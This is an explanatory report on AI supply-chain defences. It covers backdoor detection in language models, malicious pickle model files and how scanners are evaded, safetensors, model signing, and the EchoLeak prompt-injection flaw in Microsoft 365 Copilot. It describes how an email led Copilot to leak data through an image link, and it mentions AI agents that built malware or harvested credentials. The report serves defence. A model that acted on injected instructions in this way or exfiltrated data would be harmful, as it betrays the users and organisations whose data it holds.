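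*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors that always produce the same output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time, and a one-in-five error rate would make it useless for screening a whole model hub. Microsoft says the scanner is less reliable when the output varies, as with insecure code. It also needs the model's files, so customers who only have access through a provider's online service cannot use it.

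The scanner depends on the model having memorised some of its poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. They instead train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The trusted model does not learn the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

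They ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of this difference for each of eight backdoored models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. This gives an analyst a list of suspicious topics to read through, but does not establish whether the model has a backdoor. The researchers had made sure the prompts included a few topics close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such topics, which is plausible for common subjects but less so for an obscure trigger.

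Detection seems to get harder when the attacker uses fewer poisoned examples. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested an audit method on 108 models fine-tuned on poisoned data. The method identified the affected task in 53 to 56 of them, depending on the run. It succeeded for 20 to 23 of the 36 models each with 30 and 50 poisoned examples, but for only 11 or 12 of the 36 with ten. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

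Researchers have had more success at recognising a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that used a model's internal activity to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They ranked such cases above normal ones more than 99% of the time, although only in models researchers had built for the purpose. The paper also cites a specialised form of adversarial training that made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger.

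Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. Their backdoor cannot harm the user's computer until the agent issues the attacker's command, whatever the trigger. Developers can also apply least privilege, run the agent in an isolated environment, and require a person to approve risky operations.

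## Pickle model files that run code when loaded

Unlike a backdoor in a model's parameters, code in a pickle file runs as soon as a program loads the model, with all of that program's permissions. The attacker doesn't need to influence the training data or know anything about machine learning.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle can save almost any object from a running Python program, including objects of types the programmer defined. A pickle file lists instructions for rebuilding the object, which the loader carries out in order. The format has 68 kinds of instruction (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, *SafePickle*, 2026). Many of them put a value, such as a number or a piece of text, on a stack for later use. Others fetch a function by name from the Python software on the computer, or call it with values from the stack. The loader needs this ability because rebuilding an object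 often means calling the function that creates objects of its type.

A pickle file can name functions that are already installed, but it cannot define new ones, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. The loader will call the named functions even if they have nothing to do with rebuilding a model, including Python's own functions that run other programs or execute text as code.

Researchers had shown by 2011 that pickle files can run code when loaded. Python's documentation warns about this, but the behaviour is part of pickle's design, so Python's developers cannot remove it without breaking legitimate files that rely on it.

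Many AI developers share pickle files without choosing the format. PyTorch, one of the most popular libraries for building models, normally saves a model as a compressed archive with a pickle file inside. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) found that over 55% of the models it examined on Hugging Face used pickle in some form. Safer formats such as safetensors have not replaced pickle. Ohayon and colleagues counted more than 1.3 million new pickle-based files on Hugging Face over two quarters, compared with about 900,000 in safetensors.

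### What researchers found on Hugging Face

The security company JFrog scans new models on Hugging Face several times a day. In February 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models with harmful code. JFrog wrote that it had counted only "real, harmful payloads", but also that most "malicious" code on the site came from researchers and bug hunters, whose code might, for example, open the computer's calculator. JFrog then told Ars Technica that ten of the models were "truly malicious" (*Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*). Ten is therefore a better estimate of the number of attacks than 100.

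Even some of those ten may have been experiments. One model that JFrog described connected the victim's computer to an address on a South Korean research network, letting someone there run commands on the computer. The page for a near-copy of the model told people not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy machine with fake passwords to the attacker's server, but it received no commands before the connection ended a day later. JFrog still objected to the models, arguing that researchers should not publish working malicious code that contacts a real address. Users reported another near-copy as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. JFrog took the reports as a sign of real victims, although users could also have spotted the code before loading the model.

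In February 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, reported two models that Hugging Face's scanner had not marked as unsafe. Both contained code that would give someone at a fixed outside address control of the computer. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an attack, and neither imitated a popular model. The uploader had compressed them in a format that PyTorch's usual loading function cannot open, so the code could run only if a developer first unpacked them some other way. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours of the report.

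Zhao and colleagues searched far more widely, examining 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, 179 terabytes in all, on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. Their software first looked for functions that attackers commonly misuse. It then reconstructed the code in each suspicious file without running it and checked, for instance, whether the code would send information about the computer over a network. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

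After three months the team had found 91 malicious models, or about one model in 7,800, and nine datasets with malicious loading scripts. Of the 91 models, 76 were pickle-based. Some of the models were demonstrations by researchers, but other files were clearly meant to do harm. One dataset's script collected passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser and sent them to a remote server.

In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) loaded 12,973 models in an isolated environment and recorded what each one did. They found 86 suspicious models and narrowed these to 14 by manual review. Nine tried to connect to an outside computer, using near-copies of the code that JFrog had described. The other five opened a web browser, listed the files in a folder or printed a message. The team also inspected 383 models chosen at random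 and found nothing that their method had missed, but a sample of that size could easily contain no malicious models even if the method had missed a few dozen.

These counts overlap, which makes the number of attackers look larger than it was. Zhao and colleagues traced ten malicious models to one account, which JFrog had also written about.

### Incidents in 2026

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the most serious confirmed case, an intrusion into the company's own systems. A malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the company's dataset processing to run code on one of its machines. An autonomous AI agent system then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The attacker reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models. The company has since fixed both flaws.

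In November, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a remote-control program for Windows inside files in GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers. The attacker later altered the chat template, which sets how software formats each prompt, so that the model would print the command for unpacking the program.

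Zhao and colleagues had classed GGUF as safe from code injection, and the campaign doesn't contradict them, because the hidden program stays inactive until a person, or an agent with the right tools, runs the command. For the same reason, the 2,428 downloads should not count as 2,428 victims, even though the title suggests otherwise.

The same month, JFrog found an AI agent publishing models that stole credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). One of its methods used Python files that run if the user has allowed the model's custom code. The first model's malicious code ran on the agent's machine 14 seconds after upload and published the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

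Neither the July intrusion nor the GGUF campaign required pickle. If a model hub banned the format, attackers would lose the easiest way to run code on a user's computer, but they already use others.

### How scanners work and why their lists stay incomplete

A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and lists the functions the file would import. Picklescan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, compares their names with a list of dangerous functions. Hugging Face shows the names next to each file and highlights any that look suspicious. It warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains the lists only on a best-effort basis.

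*Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that a list of forbidden functions could be complete only if someone had examined every function in practically every Python library. Programmers also keep publishing new libraries. To show that such lists have gaps, Trail of Bits uploaded a test file that used a dangerous function, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it. JFrog had done much the same with its own test model in 2024.

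Lists of names also cause false alarms, because a name shows which function a file calls but not why. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 91% of the supposedly dangerous calls were to one function, which reads an object's attributes. They found no case of anyone misusing it.

Fickling, the scanner from Trail of Bits, can instead use an allowlist, accepting only functions known to be safe and blocking everything else, including any new dangerous function. This is practical because most popular models use the same few functions. Trail of Bits built the list from 3,000 pickle files in the most downloaded repositories. In the company's own test, the scanner caught every malicious file and correctly passed 99% of the harmless ones. Trail of Bits made the malicious files by inserting harmful code into ordinary model files, so they may have been easier to catch than an attacker's best work.

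### How accurate the scanners are

Hugging Face's scanner flagged about 60% of the 8,604 PyTorch, pickle and Joblib files in a sample studied by Casey and colleagues. They reported a figure of 38% for all unsafe formats, which makes the scanner look worse than it is because it includes NumPy and ONNX files. A pickle scanner does not cover those formats, and Zhao and colleagues consider them safe from code injection. The unflagged PyTorch, pickle and Joblib files were not necessarily missed attacks, since nearly all pickle files are harmless.

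A fairer test needs files already labelled as malicious or harmless. Ohayon and colleagues collected 727 pickle-based files from Hugging Face, converted their instructions into readable Python code and labelled 79 of the files as malicious. They also used 337 files that another team had gathered to test PickleBall, a tool that restricts what a pickle file may do. They ran the existing scanners and their own scanner, SafePickle, on both sets.

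| Scanner | Own set: malicious caught | Own set: harmless passed | PickleBall set: malicious caught | PickleBall set: harmless passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | 97% | 0% | 97% | 93% |
| ModelScan | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fickling | 57% | 86% | 88% | 57% |
| ClamAV (general antivirus) | 4% | over 99% | 27% | 99% |
| SafePickle | 88% | 97% | 93% | 61% |

ModelScan caught every malicious file because it flagged every file, including the harmless ones. Picklescan also flagged every harmless file in the first set, but hardly any in the second, so a scanner's measured accuracy depends heavily on which files the tester chooses. Fickling's score on the first set is far below the company's own result. Ohayon and colleagues describe its rule-based warnings rather than its allowlist, which may explain the difference.

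SafePickle counts how often each of 68 kinds of instruction appears in a file, then divides each count by the total to get that instruction's share. A machine learning classifier learns which mixtures of instructions are typical of malicious files. SafePickle doesn't use a list of functions, on the reasoning that malicious files have an unusual structure whichever function they call.

The team compared scanners by F1 score, which combines the share of malicious files that a scanner catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the team's own files, the reported scores are 90.0 for SafePickle and 62.8 for the best existing scanner. These scores are not comparable, because 90.0 matches the average of SafePickle's F1 scores for malicious and harmless files, while the existing scanners' scores cover malicious files only. The detection rates in the table give SafePickle an F1 score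 of about 82 for malicious files, which is still the highest on this set, but by a smaller margin.

SafePickle scored lower than Picklescan on the PickleBall files, which were unfamiliar to it because Ohayon and colleagues had trained it on their own collection. They reported 81.2 for SafePickle and 86.8 for Picklescan, a comparison that the abstract leaves out. The detection rates imply that SafePickle's score was below 60, because it wrongly flagged about four in ten harmless files. SafePickle detected all nine files that the team built using published methods for evading scanners, while the existing scanners failed on most of them. The team has not yet tested SafePickle against an attacker who knows what it measures.

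False alarms matter more on a real hub than in these tests because malicious models are so rare. If one model in 7,800 is malicious, as in the study by Zhao and colleagues, and a scanner performs as well as SafePickle did on its own files, it would catch about 113 of the 129 malicious models in a million and raise roughly 31,000 false alarms. A hub cannot investigate all of those by hand, and users who keep seeing warnings on harmless files may start ignoring warnings.

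### When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

Even a complete list of dangerous functions would not help if the scanner misread the file. ReversingLabs noticed that the two models from 2025 contained damaged pickle files, with the malicious code near the beginning. Picklescan checked whether a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it stopped with an error. The loader carries out each instruction as it reads it, so it ran the malicious code before reaching the damage. ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless test file that wrote a line of text to disk.

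This mismatch is hard to rule out because pickle has no official specification. Python comes with two loaders, one written in Python and a faster one written in C, and a separate module that reads pickle instructions without running them. The main scanners rely on this module. Applegate and Kellas (2026), in *PICKLEFUZZER*, looked for files that the three programs treat differently. Their tool generated random but valid pickle files, gave each one to all three programs, and checked whether any reported an error that the others did not. It also compared what the two loaders held in memory at the end.

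The tool ran for a week, and then for another 12 hours with larger files. It found 14 differences, all within the first ten minutes of a run. Four of them could let a malicious file past a scanner, because the reading module stopped with an error on a file that at least one loader would run. The researchers reported them to Python's developers, who had fixed three of the four by the time the paper appeared. A bug bounty programme paid the researchers $750.

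A person who spent about 60 hours studying the same code also found 14 differences, including four that the tool had missed. Applegate and Kellas acknowledge that their tool may be finding only shallow errors, and random testing cannot show that none remain. But all four dangerous differences, like the damaged files from 2025, made the scanner report an error. A company that treats an unreadable file as unsafe, rather than as a file with no detected threats, would have stopped them all, but it would also reject some harmless, unusual files.

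### Scanning as one layer of protection

ReversingLabs reports that Hugging Face said it could ban pickle files, do nothing, or make them as safe as possible. It chose the third option. After the 2025 report, it changed Picklescan to find threats in damaged files. It also displays results from outside scanners, including one from JFrog. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that JFrog's scanner examines what the code in a model file does, because such code is not always malicious. The company also developed safetensors, lets uploaders sign their changes, and runs a bug bounty programme.

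When JFrog wrote about Hugging Face in 2024, the site marked unsafe models but still let people download them. That leaves users to decide whether to trust a model, and some never see the warning because their software fetches and loads models automatically. A company can address this by scanning every model itself before any program opens it.

Hugging Face also advises people to load files from users and organisations they trust. This helps, but an attacker may be able to publish under a trusted name. Zhao and colleagues describe how an attacker could do this by using a stolen access token or registering a name that a respected organisation has abandoned.

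Scanning is still worth doing because it takes little effort, catches known methods and forces attackers to find new ones, but it is not enough on its own to protect a company's network from an unknown file. Where possible, a company can accept only formats that cannot hold code. It can load any remaining pickle files on an isolated machine, as Casey and colleagues did when they tested suspicious models.

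That machine should hold no passwords or keys that give access to other systems. The attacker in the July intrusion started on a processing machine and collected cloud credentials from there.

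## Safetensors, restricted loading and signed models

Developers can stop a model file from running a stranger's code by storing the model in a format that has no executable instructions, or by keeping pickle and having the loader refuse most of its instructions. Signing is a separate measure that guards against impostors and tampering.

### The layout of a safetensors file

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. The format stores tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up a model's parameters. A safetensors file has three parts, according to the format's technical documentation, *Crate safetensors* on docs.rs. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and the positions where its data begins and ends. The rest of the file contains the numbers.

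Suppose the header lists a tensor of 16-bit numbers with the shape 1 × 16 × 256. The tensor then has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, so its data must take up exactly 8,192 bytes. The loader can check this before it uses the data. Its source code, also on docs.rs, defines one error for files in which the shape, type and positions don't match and another for headers larger than 100 megabytes.

To read this layout, the loader only has to look up positions and read numbers. The layout has no equivalent of pickle's instructions for fetching and calling functions. A header can also include free-form text, but the format doesn't require the loader to do more than pass it on.

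Because the format is so simple, a safetensors file does not describe how the model's layers fit together. Software on the user's computer has to supply that information. Popular libraries already include common designs, but someone who publishes an unusual design has to provide code for it separately.

Safetensors also loads quickly, and a program can read one tensor without loading the rest of the file. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes it as the default format on the company's hub. Hugging Face handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026 and is working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch may use the format to save models.

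### How much pickle remains

In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked the model formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points over about two years. By March 2025 there were 16,661 such repositories, and about 44.9% of them contained a pickle file. Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the period, according to Applegate and Kellas.

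The 2.1 billion figure overstates how often people load pickle files. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were of repositories that also offered safetensors, and many of those users may have loaded only the safer copy. The other 400 million or so were of repositories that had pickle files but no safetensors version. Pickle was the only format for 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer survey, found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Kellas and colleagues also included older repositories that people still download, so the difference between their 45% and this 9.3% does not measure a decline over time. The two figures do suggest that most developers of popular new models have moved away from pickle, while many older models still use it.

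The 929 repositories held 9,544 pickle files, about ten each. Counting files rather than repositories therefore makes pickle look more common, which may partly explain why Ohayon and colleagues found more new pickle files than safetensors files on the site. Some widely used models are also distributed as pickle files. The files in the newer survey included models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

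### PyTorch's weights-only mode

PyTorch still saves models with pickle by default, but it now restricts what a file can do during loading. In weights-only mode, the loader cannot import software that the file names, and it can call only the functions needed to rebuild tensors and a few simple kinds of data. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) recommends saving a model as a state dict, which pairs each parameter's name with its tensor. Weights-only mode can load ordinary state dicts.

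The mode appeared in 2022, but users had to switch it on themselves until version 2.6. The developer mikaylagawarecki announced the new default in *BC-Breaking Change*, citing a case at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, where an intern had reportedly attacked training runs by putting code into saved models. The developer promised only an incremental improvement in safety and warned that files containing a whole model object, rather than a state dict, would no longer load by default.

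A developer who tries to load such a file gets an error message with two suggested fixes, both meant only for files whose source the developer trusts. The developer can turn weights-only mode off or add the blocked functions to the permitted list. Turning the mode off is easier, and some libraries do it for their users. The language-processing library flair, for example, disables it so that its own models will load.

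Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the default list would block. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. A company can set PyTorch to use weights-only mode even where a library has turned it off, but it must then do without these models or approve their functions one by one.

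In 2025 the researcher Ji'an Zhou reported that a malicious file could run commands on the user's computer even with weights-only mode on. In the advisory, which Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces, Zhou points out that PyTorch's documentation described the mode as safe, so people were relying on it for protection. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and lists every PyTorch version up to 2.5.1 as vulnerable.

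PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and was the first release to use restricted loading by default. Users who had turned on restricted loading themselves in an earlier version were therefore still exposed until they upgraded. The advisory describes a mistake in PyTorch's code and does not suggest that restricted loading is unworkable.

### PickleBall's policy for each library

A single list of permitted functions for every model has to be short, so it blocks harmless models that need an unusual function. Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, instead works out a separate list for each library from the library's source code. A library such as flair defines a class for its models that specifies what data a model object contains. A harmless file should need only the functions that rebuild an object of that class.

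PickleBall starts with the model's class and follows two rules:

- If the class names its own function for rebuilding objects, PickleBall allows the loader to call that function, then examines the types of data the function receives.
- Otherwise, it allows the loader to create objects of that class, then examines the class's variants and the types of data they contain.

It applies the same rules to every new class it finds until none remain. This produces two lists, one of functions and classes that a file may import and a much shorter one of those it may call. For YOLOv11, an image-recognition library, a file may import 1,816 items but call only 61.

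This analysis can miss things because Python lets programmers attach new data to an object at any time. When a file refers to something that is not on the import list, PickleBall substitutes an inactive placeholder and continues loading. It stops with an error only if the program later tries to use the placeholder. Twelve flair models loaded this way because the missing items were information left over from training that the models never used.

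The team tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. They compared it with weights-only mode and two scanners.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged | Harmless models loaded or passed |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (scanner) | 75 of 84 | 236 of 252 |
| ModelTracer (scanner) | 44 of 84 | 252 of 252 |
| Weights-only mode | 84 of 84 | 157 of 252 |
| PickleBall | 84 of 84 | 201 of 252 |

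The ModelScan result conflicts with the test by Ohayon and colleagues, in which the same scanner flagged every file in a nearly identical collection. The two teams may have used different versions or counted warnings differently.

PickleBall's advantage over weights-only mode came from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO. Weights-only mode loaded none of their 95 models, and PickleBall loaded 46. PickleBall did slightly worse than weights-only mode on one other library, where two models loaded a second pickle file while running. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 involved YOLO models, which use inconsistent names for the same components. This problem looks solvable with further engineering.

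PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, but this is limited evidence of its security because none of them was designed to get past it. Other researchers' scanners had already found 82, and the team made the other two to get past scanners. The test shows that existing attacks call functions that a benign model does not need. Kellas and colleagues know of no attack that does harm by combining permitted functions, but they leave open whether an attacker who knew the policy could build one.

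PickleBall took a median of only 14 seconds to produce a policy and slowed loading by a median of 1.75%. But the team had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work, and someone must produce a new policy when a library changes. The team suggests that library maintainers publish a policy with each release, which would spare users this work.

### Keras's safe mode and "safe" labels

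Keras, another popular library for building models, saves a model as an archive that contains its weights and a JSON file describing its layers. JSON is plain data, but Keras creates the objects named in the file when it loads the model. A Lambda layer can contain Python code written by the model's author. Keras's safe mode, which is on by default, blocks such code.

In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested whether this and similar protections work. They examined Keras and Skops, a library that saves scikit-learn models and advertises "secure persistence." By studying the source code, they found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in each library, that all let a model file run code of the attacker's choice when loaded.

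The first Keras flaw was that the JSON description could name a function from outside Keras, which the library would call as though it were a layer. Keras's developers responded by limiting imports to trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The team then found a second flaw, which let an attacker misuse functions inside Keras, including one that switched safe mode off. The third flaw was that Keras accepted the safe-mode setting for an older file format but silently ignored it.

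Skops asks users to approve any unfamiliar types of object in a file. In two of the Skops flaws, the names it checked were not always the ones it used, so a user could approve something harmless while the library ran something else. The third flaw was in a feature for writing model descriptions, which switched to a pickle-based loader without warning if the file was not in the expected format. The developers of both libraries have fixed the flaws.

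Google's security team initially declined to treat the problem with the older Keras format as a vulnerability. It told the researchers not to rely on safe mode for that level of protection and said the name was "maybe a poor name." It compared loading an untrusted model to running untrusted code. Keras's developers disagreed and fixed the problem, so users had received conflicting accounts of what safe mode was for.

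Digregorio and colleagues also uploaded their test files to Hugging Face, with the company's permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. None of the site's scanners supported the Skops format. For two malicious Skops files, one scanner returned "No issue" and another "not a model," and the site displayed these results as "Safe." It marked harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer "Unsafe."

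To see how such wording affects people, the team surveyed 53 practitioners who had loaded or shared models. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average comfort with loading a shared Keras model was 4.5 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. The number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to eight. PyTorch's more modestly named weights-only setting raised average comfort less, from 5.9 to 7.0.

The researchers conclude that security-oriented names create misplaced trust. The survey only partly supports this, because safe mode does block one easy attack and so justifies some extra comfort. The stronger evidence is that only eight of the 53 respondents still worried about code execution, even though the researchers had just found three ways to achieve it. The sample was small, and the researchers reached people through social media and personal contacts, so the averages may not hold for practitioners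 in general.

### What a safe file format leaves open

Two of the six Keras and Skops flaws let code in through older formats that use pickle. The other four arose because a library turned descriptive text into function calls. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a format's name or type is a poor guide to its safety, and that users should ask what a file can express and what the library does with it. They did not test safetensors, which can express much less than a Keras archive.

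A repository can also include ordinary Python code beside its weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs such code only if the user sets an option to trust it, but some models will not work otherwise. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that adoption of protective options like this one and weights-only mode remains low because of compatibility worries. By contrast, PyTorch Hub's normal loading function downloads a repository from GitHub and runs the loading code it finds there, even if the model's weights are in the safest available format.

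Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version in the repository for people with older software. A program that loads the pickle version gets no security benefit from the conversion.

Any loader can also have bugs in its file-reading code, even if the format cannot call functions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) describes a second flaw that Ji'an Zhou found in PyTorch's weights-only mode. The loader did not check some instructions and sizes properly, so a malicious file could corrupt memory and potentially run code. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), three days after publication the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw.

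Fixes can take a long time to reach users. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of the Debian operating system as still vulnerable. PyTorch's documentation now warns that weights-only mode may still allow memory corruption and does not stop a file from crashing or overloading a program. Safetensors is a simpler format, so its loader has fewer chances to go wrong, which is a good reason to prefer it even to well-restricted pickle.

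Safetensors, restricted loading and signing do not test how a model behaves, so a model with a backdoor in its weights can load from a safetensors file without error.

### How model signing works

A format check cannot show whether a file came from the developer named on its page. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduces a standard for verifying this, published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The publisher's software computes a cryptographic hash of every file in the model, including settings and tokenizer files. It then signs the list of hashes and saves the signature as a separate file.

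To verify a model, the user's software recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. An attacker who changed a file could update the list to match, but then the signature would no longer match the list. The user must also specify whose signature to expect, because an attacker can produce a valid signature in their own name.

Publishers can sign a model with a long-term key or use Sigstore, an open-source service that doesn't require them to store one. Sigstore confirms the publisher's identity through an ordinary login, issues a short-lived certificate, and records the signing in a public log. A company can check this log for signatures that others made in its name.

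NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, automatically signed models as people uploaded them. This is convenient, but someone who took over an uploader's account could upload a malicious model and get a valid signature for it, although the log would show when this happened.

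Far fewer users seem to check model signatures than are able to. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that publishers sign models but that checking the signatures on download "remains manual." Red Hat offers a tool that checks signatures automatically before a model starts on a company's servers, though administrators must mark the programs it should cover.

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) studied systems that verified the weights but not the templates and other text files that accompany them, and found that an attacker could change the model's behaviour through those files. Signing and checking the whole release prevents the attack. The OpenSSF format allows this, but many projects treat templates as freely editable after release.

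Signatures also rarely cover the version of a model that people run at home. Many users download a quantised copy, whose parameters have been rounded to fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the original developer usually makes this copy, and the developer's signature on the original cannot verify it. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature only identifies them and does not prove that they rounded the parameters honestly.

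Users could settle this by repeating the rounding and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded enough information to do so. The missing details include how the publisher compiled the conversion software, which can slightly change the software's arithmetic and therefore the finished file.

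The count is zero partly because GGUF has no field for these details. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information. When they supplied two missing settings, they exactly reproduced seven of the eight target files. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every system they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%. Publishers could therefore make most such copies checkable with little effort or loss of quality, although a faithful copy of a malicious original would still pass.

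### One download, four checks

Suppose the engineers building the email assistant choose a model with seven billion parameters. Its repository contains a 14-gigabyte safetensors file, an older copy in pickle format, JSON settings, a chat template, a Python file and a signature.

Cautious users download a model's safetensors file instead of the pickle copy, which stops an attack that hides code among the weights. They also leave out the Python file that comes with the model. If the model will not run without that file, they have to review it as they would any other program from a stranger, or choose a different model.

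Next they check the loader. They install the latest version, leave custom code disabled, and plan to open the model first on an isolated machine. Updating protects them from files that exploit known bugs, including files with settings that an older library might turn into function calls, but they still need the isolated machine in case a file exploits a bug that nobody has reported.

Before opening any files, the engineers compute a hash of each one and compare it with the hash the developer published. A match rules out a damaged download or a file that someone swapped on a mirror site. However, an attacker who controls the model's page can replace both the file and the hash beside it. The engineers therefore keep their own record of the hashes to notice if the files change between this review and when the assistant goes into use.

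The signature protects against an attacker who controls the page. The engineers verify it against the developer's identity, which they looked up on the developer's own website, and confirm that it covers the settings and chat template as well as the weights. An impostor with a similar name would fail this check, and so would someone who broke into the developer's hub account but did not have the signing key.

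A backdoor from poisoned training data would pass all four checks.

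## EchoLeak, an email that gave instructions to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Checks on a downloaded model end when the model goes into use, and the engineers' email assistant then takes in text from anyone who knows a staff address. In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak in a real product of this kind, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The flaw would have let an outsider steal private company data by sending a single email to an employee, who would not have had to click on anything.

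### From an outside email to an outside server

Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. Ravia (2025), who heads the team that found the flaw, explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that Copilot first searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. It then passes the question and whatever looks relevant to a language model, which was OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can send an employee an email, and Copilot's searches included outside mail.

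A trust boundary is a line between parts of a system that deserve different amounts of trust. The attack crossed three:

1. The employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, and the search returns the attacker's email as relevant. The email's text is now in the model's input next to internal documents.
2. The model treats the email's text as an instruction. It picks out sensitive information from the rest of its input and writes it into the web address of an outside resource in its reply.
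3. The employee's software loads that resource automatically, much as a browser loads the pictures on a page. The request carries the address, and the data inside it, to the attacker's server.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later analysis from George Washington University, lists the safeguards Microsoft had in place. A classifier looked for prompt injection in incoming text, a filter removed outside links from replies, and a browser policy limited the sites from which Copilot's page could load content. Aim's researchers got past all three safeguards, none of which could stop the model from acting on the email once the text had reached it.

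Detecting malicious instructions was difficult for the classifier because business email is full of requests to the reader, and Ravia points out that a request meant for a model can look just like one meant for a colleague. The examples needed to train a better classifier are also scarce.

Ravia describes EchoLeak as a "zero-click" attack, which is accurate, although Copilot would not have read the email until the employee asked it something. That condition is easily met in a company that has bought Copilot, and the researchers got their email to turn up in response to questions on various topics. The employee would have seen, at most, something like a broken image.

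Copilot could leak only what was in the model's input at that moment, such as the chat history, the documents it had just retrieved, and the names of the user and the organisation. One reply could not have exposed a company's whole archive, but each later question that led Copilot to retrieve the email could have exposed another set of documents.

### Severity, repair and harm

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knows of no administrator setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack before then. Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711.

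Microsoft's advisory, which the public database GCVE (2025) reproduces, describes EchoLeak as "Ai command injection" that discloses information over a network. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while NIST's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both agree that an attacker needs no account and no help from the user, and that the threat to confidential data is serious. Microsoft scored it higher because it judged that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component and could alter some information as well as reveal it. It is debatable whether an employee's files count as beyond Copilot, and the scoring system is older than products of this kind.

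Nobody seems to have been harmed. Microsoft told Aim that the flaw had affected no customers, and three days after the disclosure the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation.

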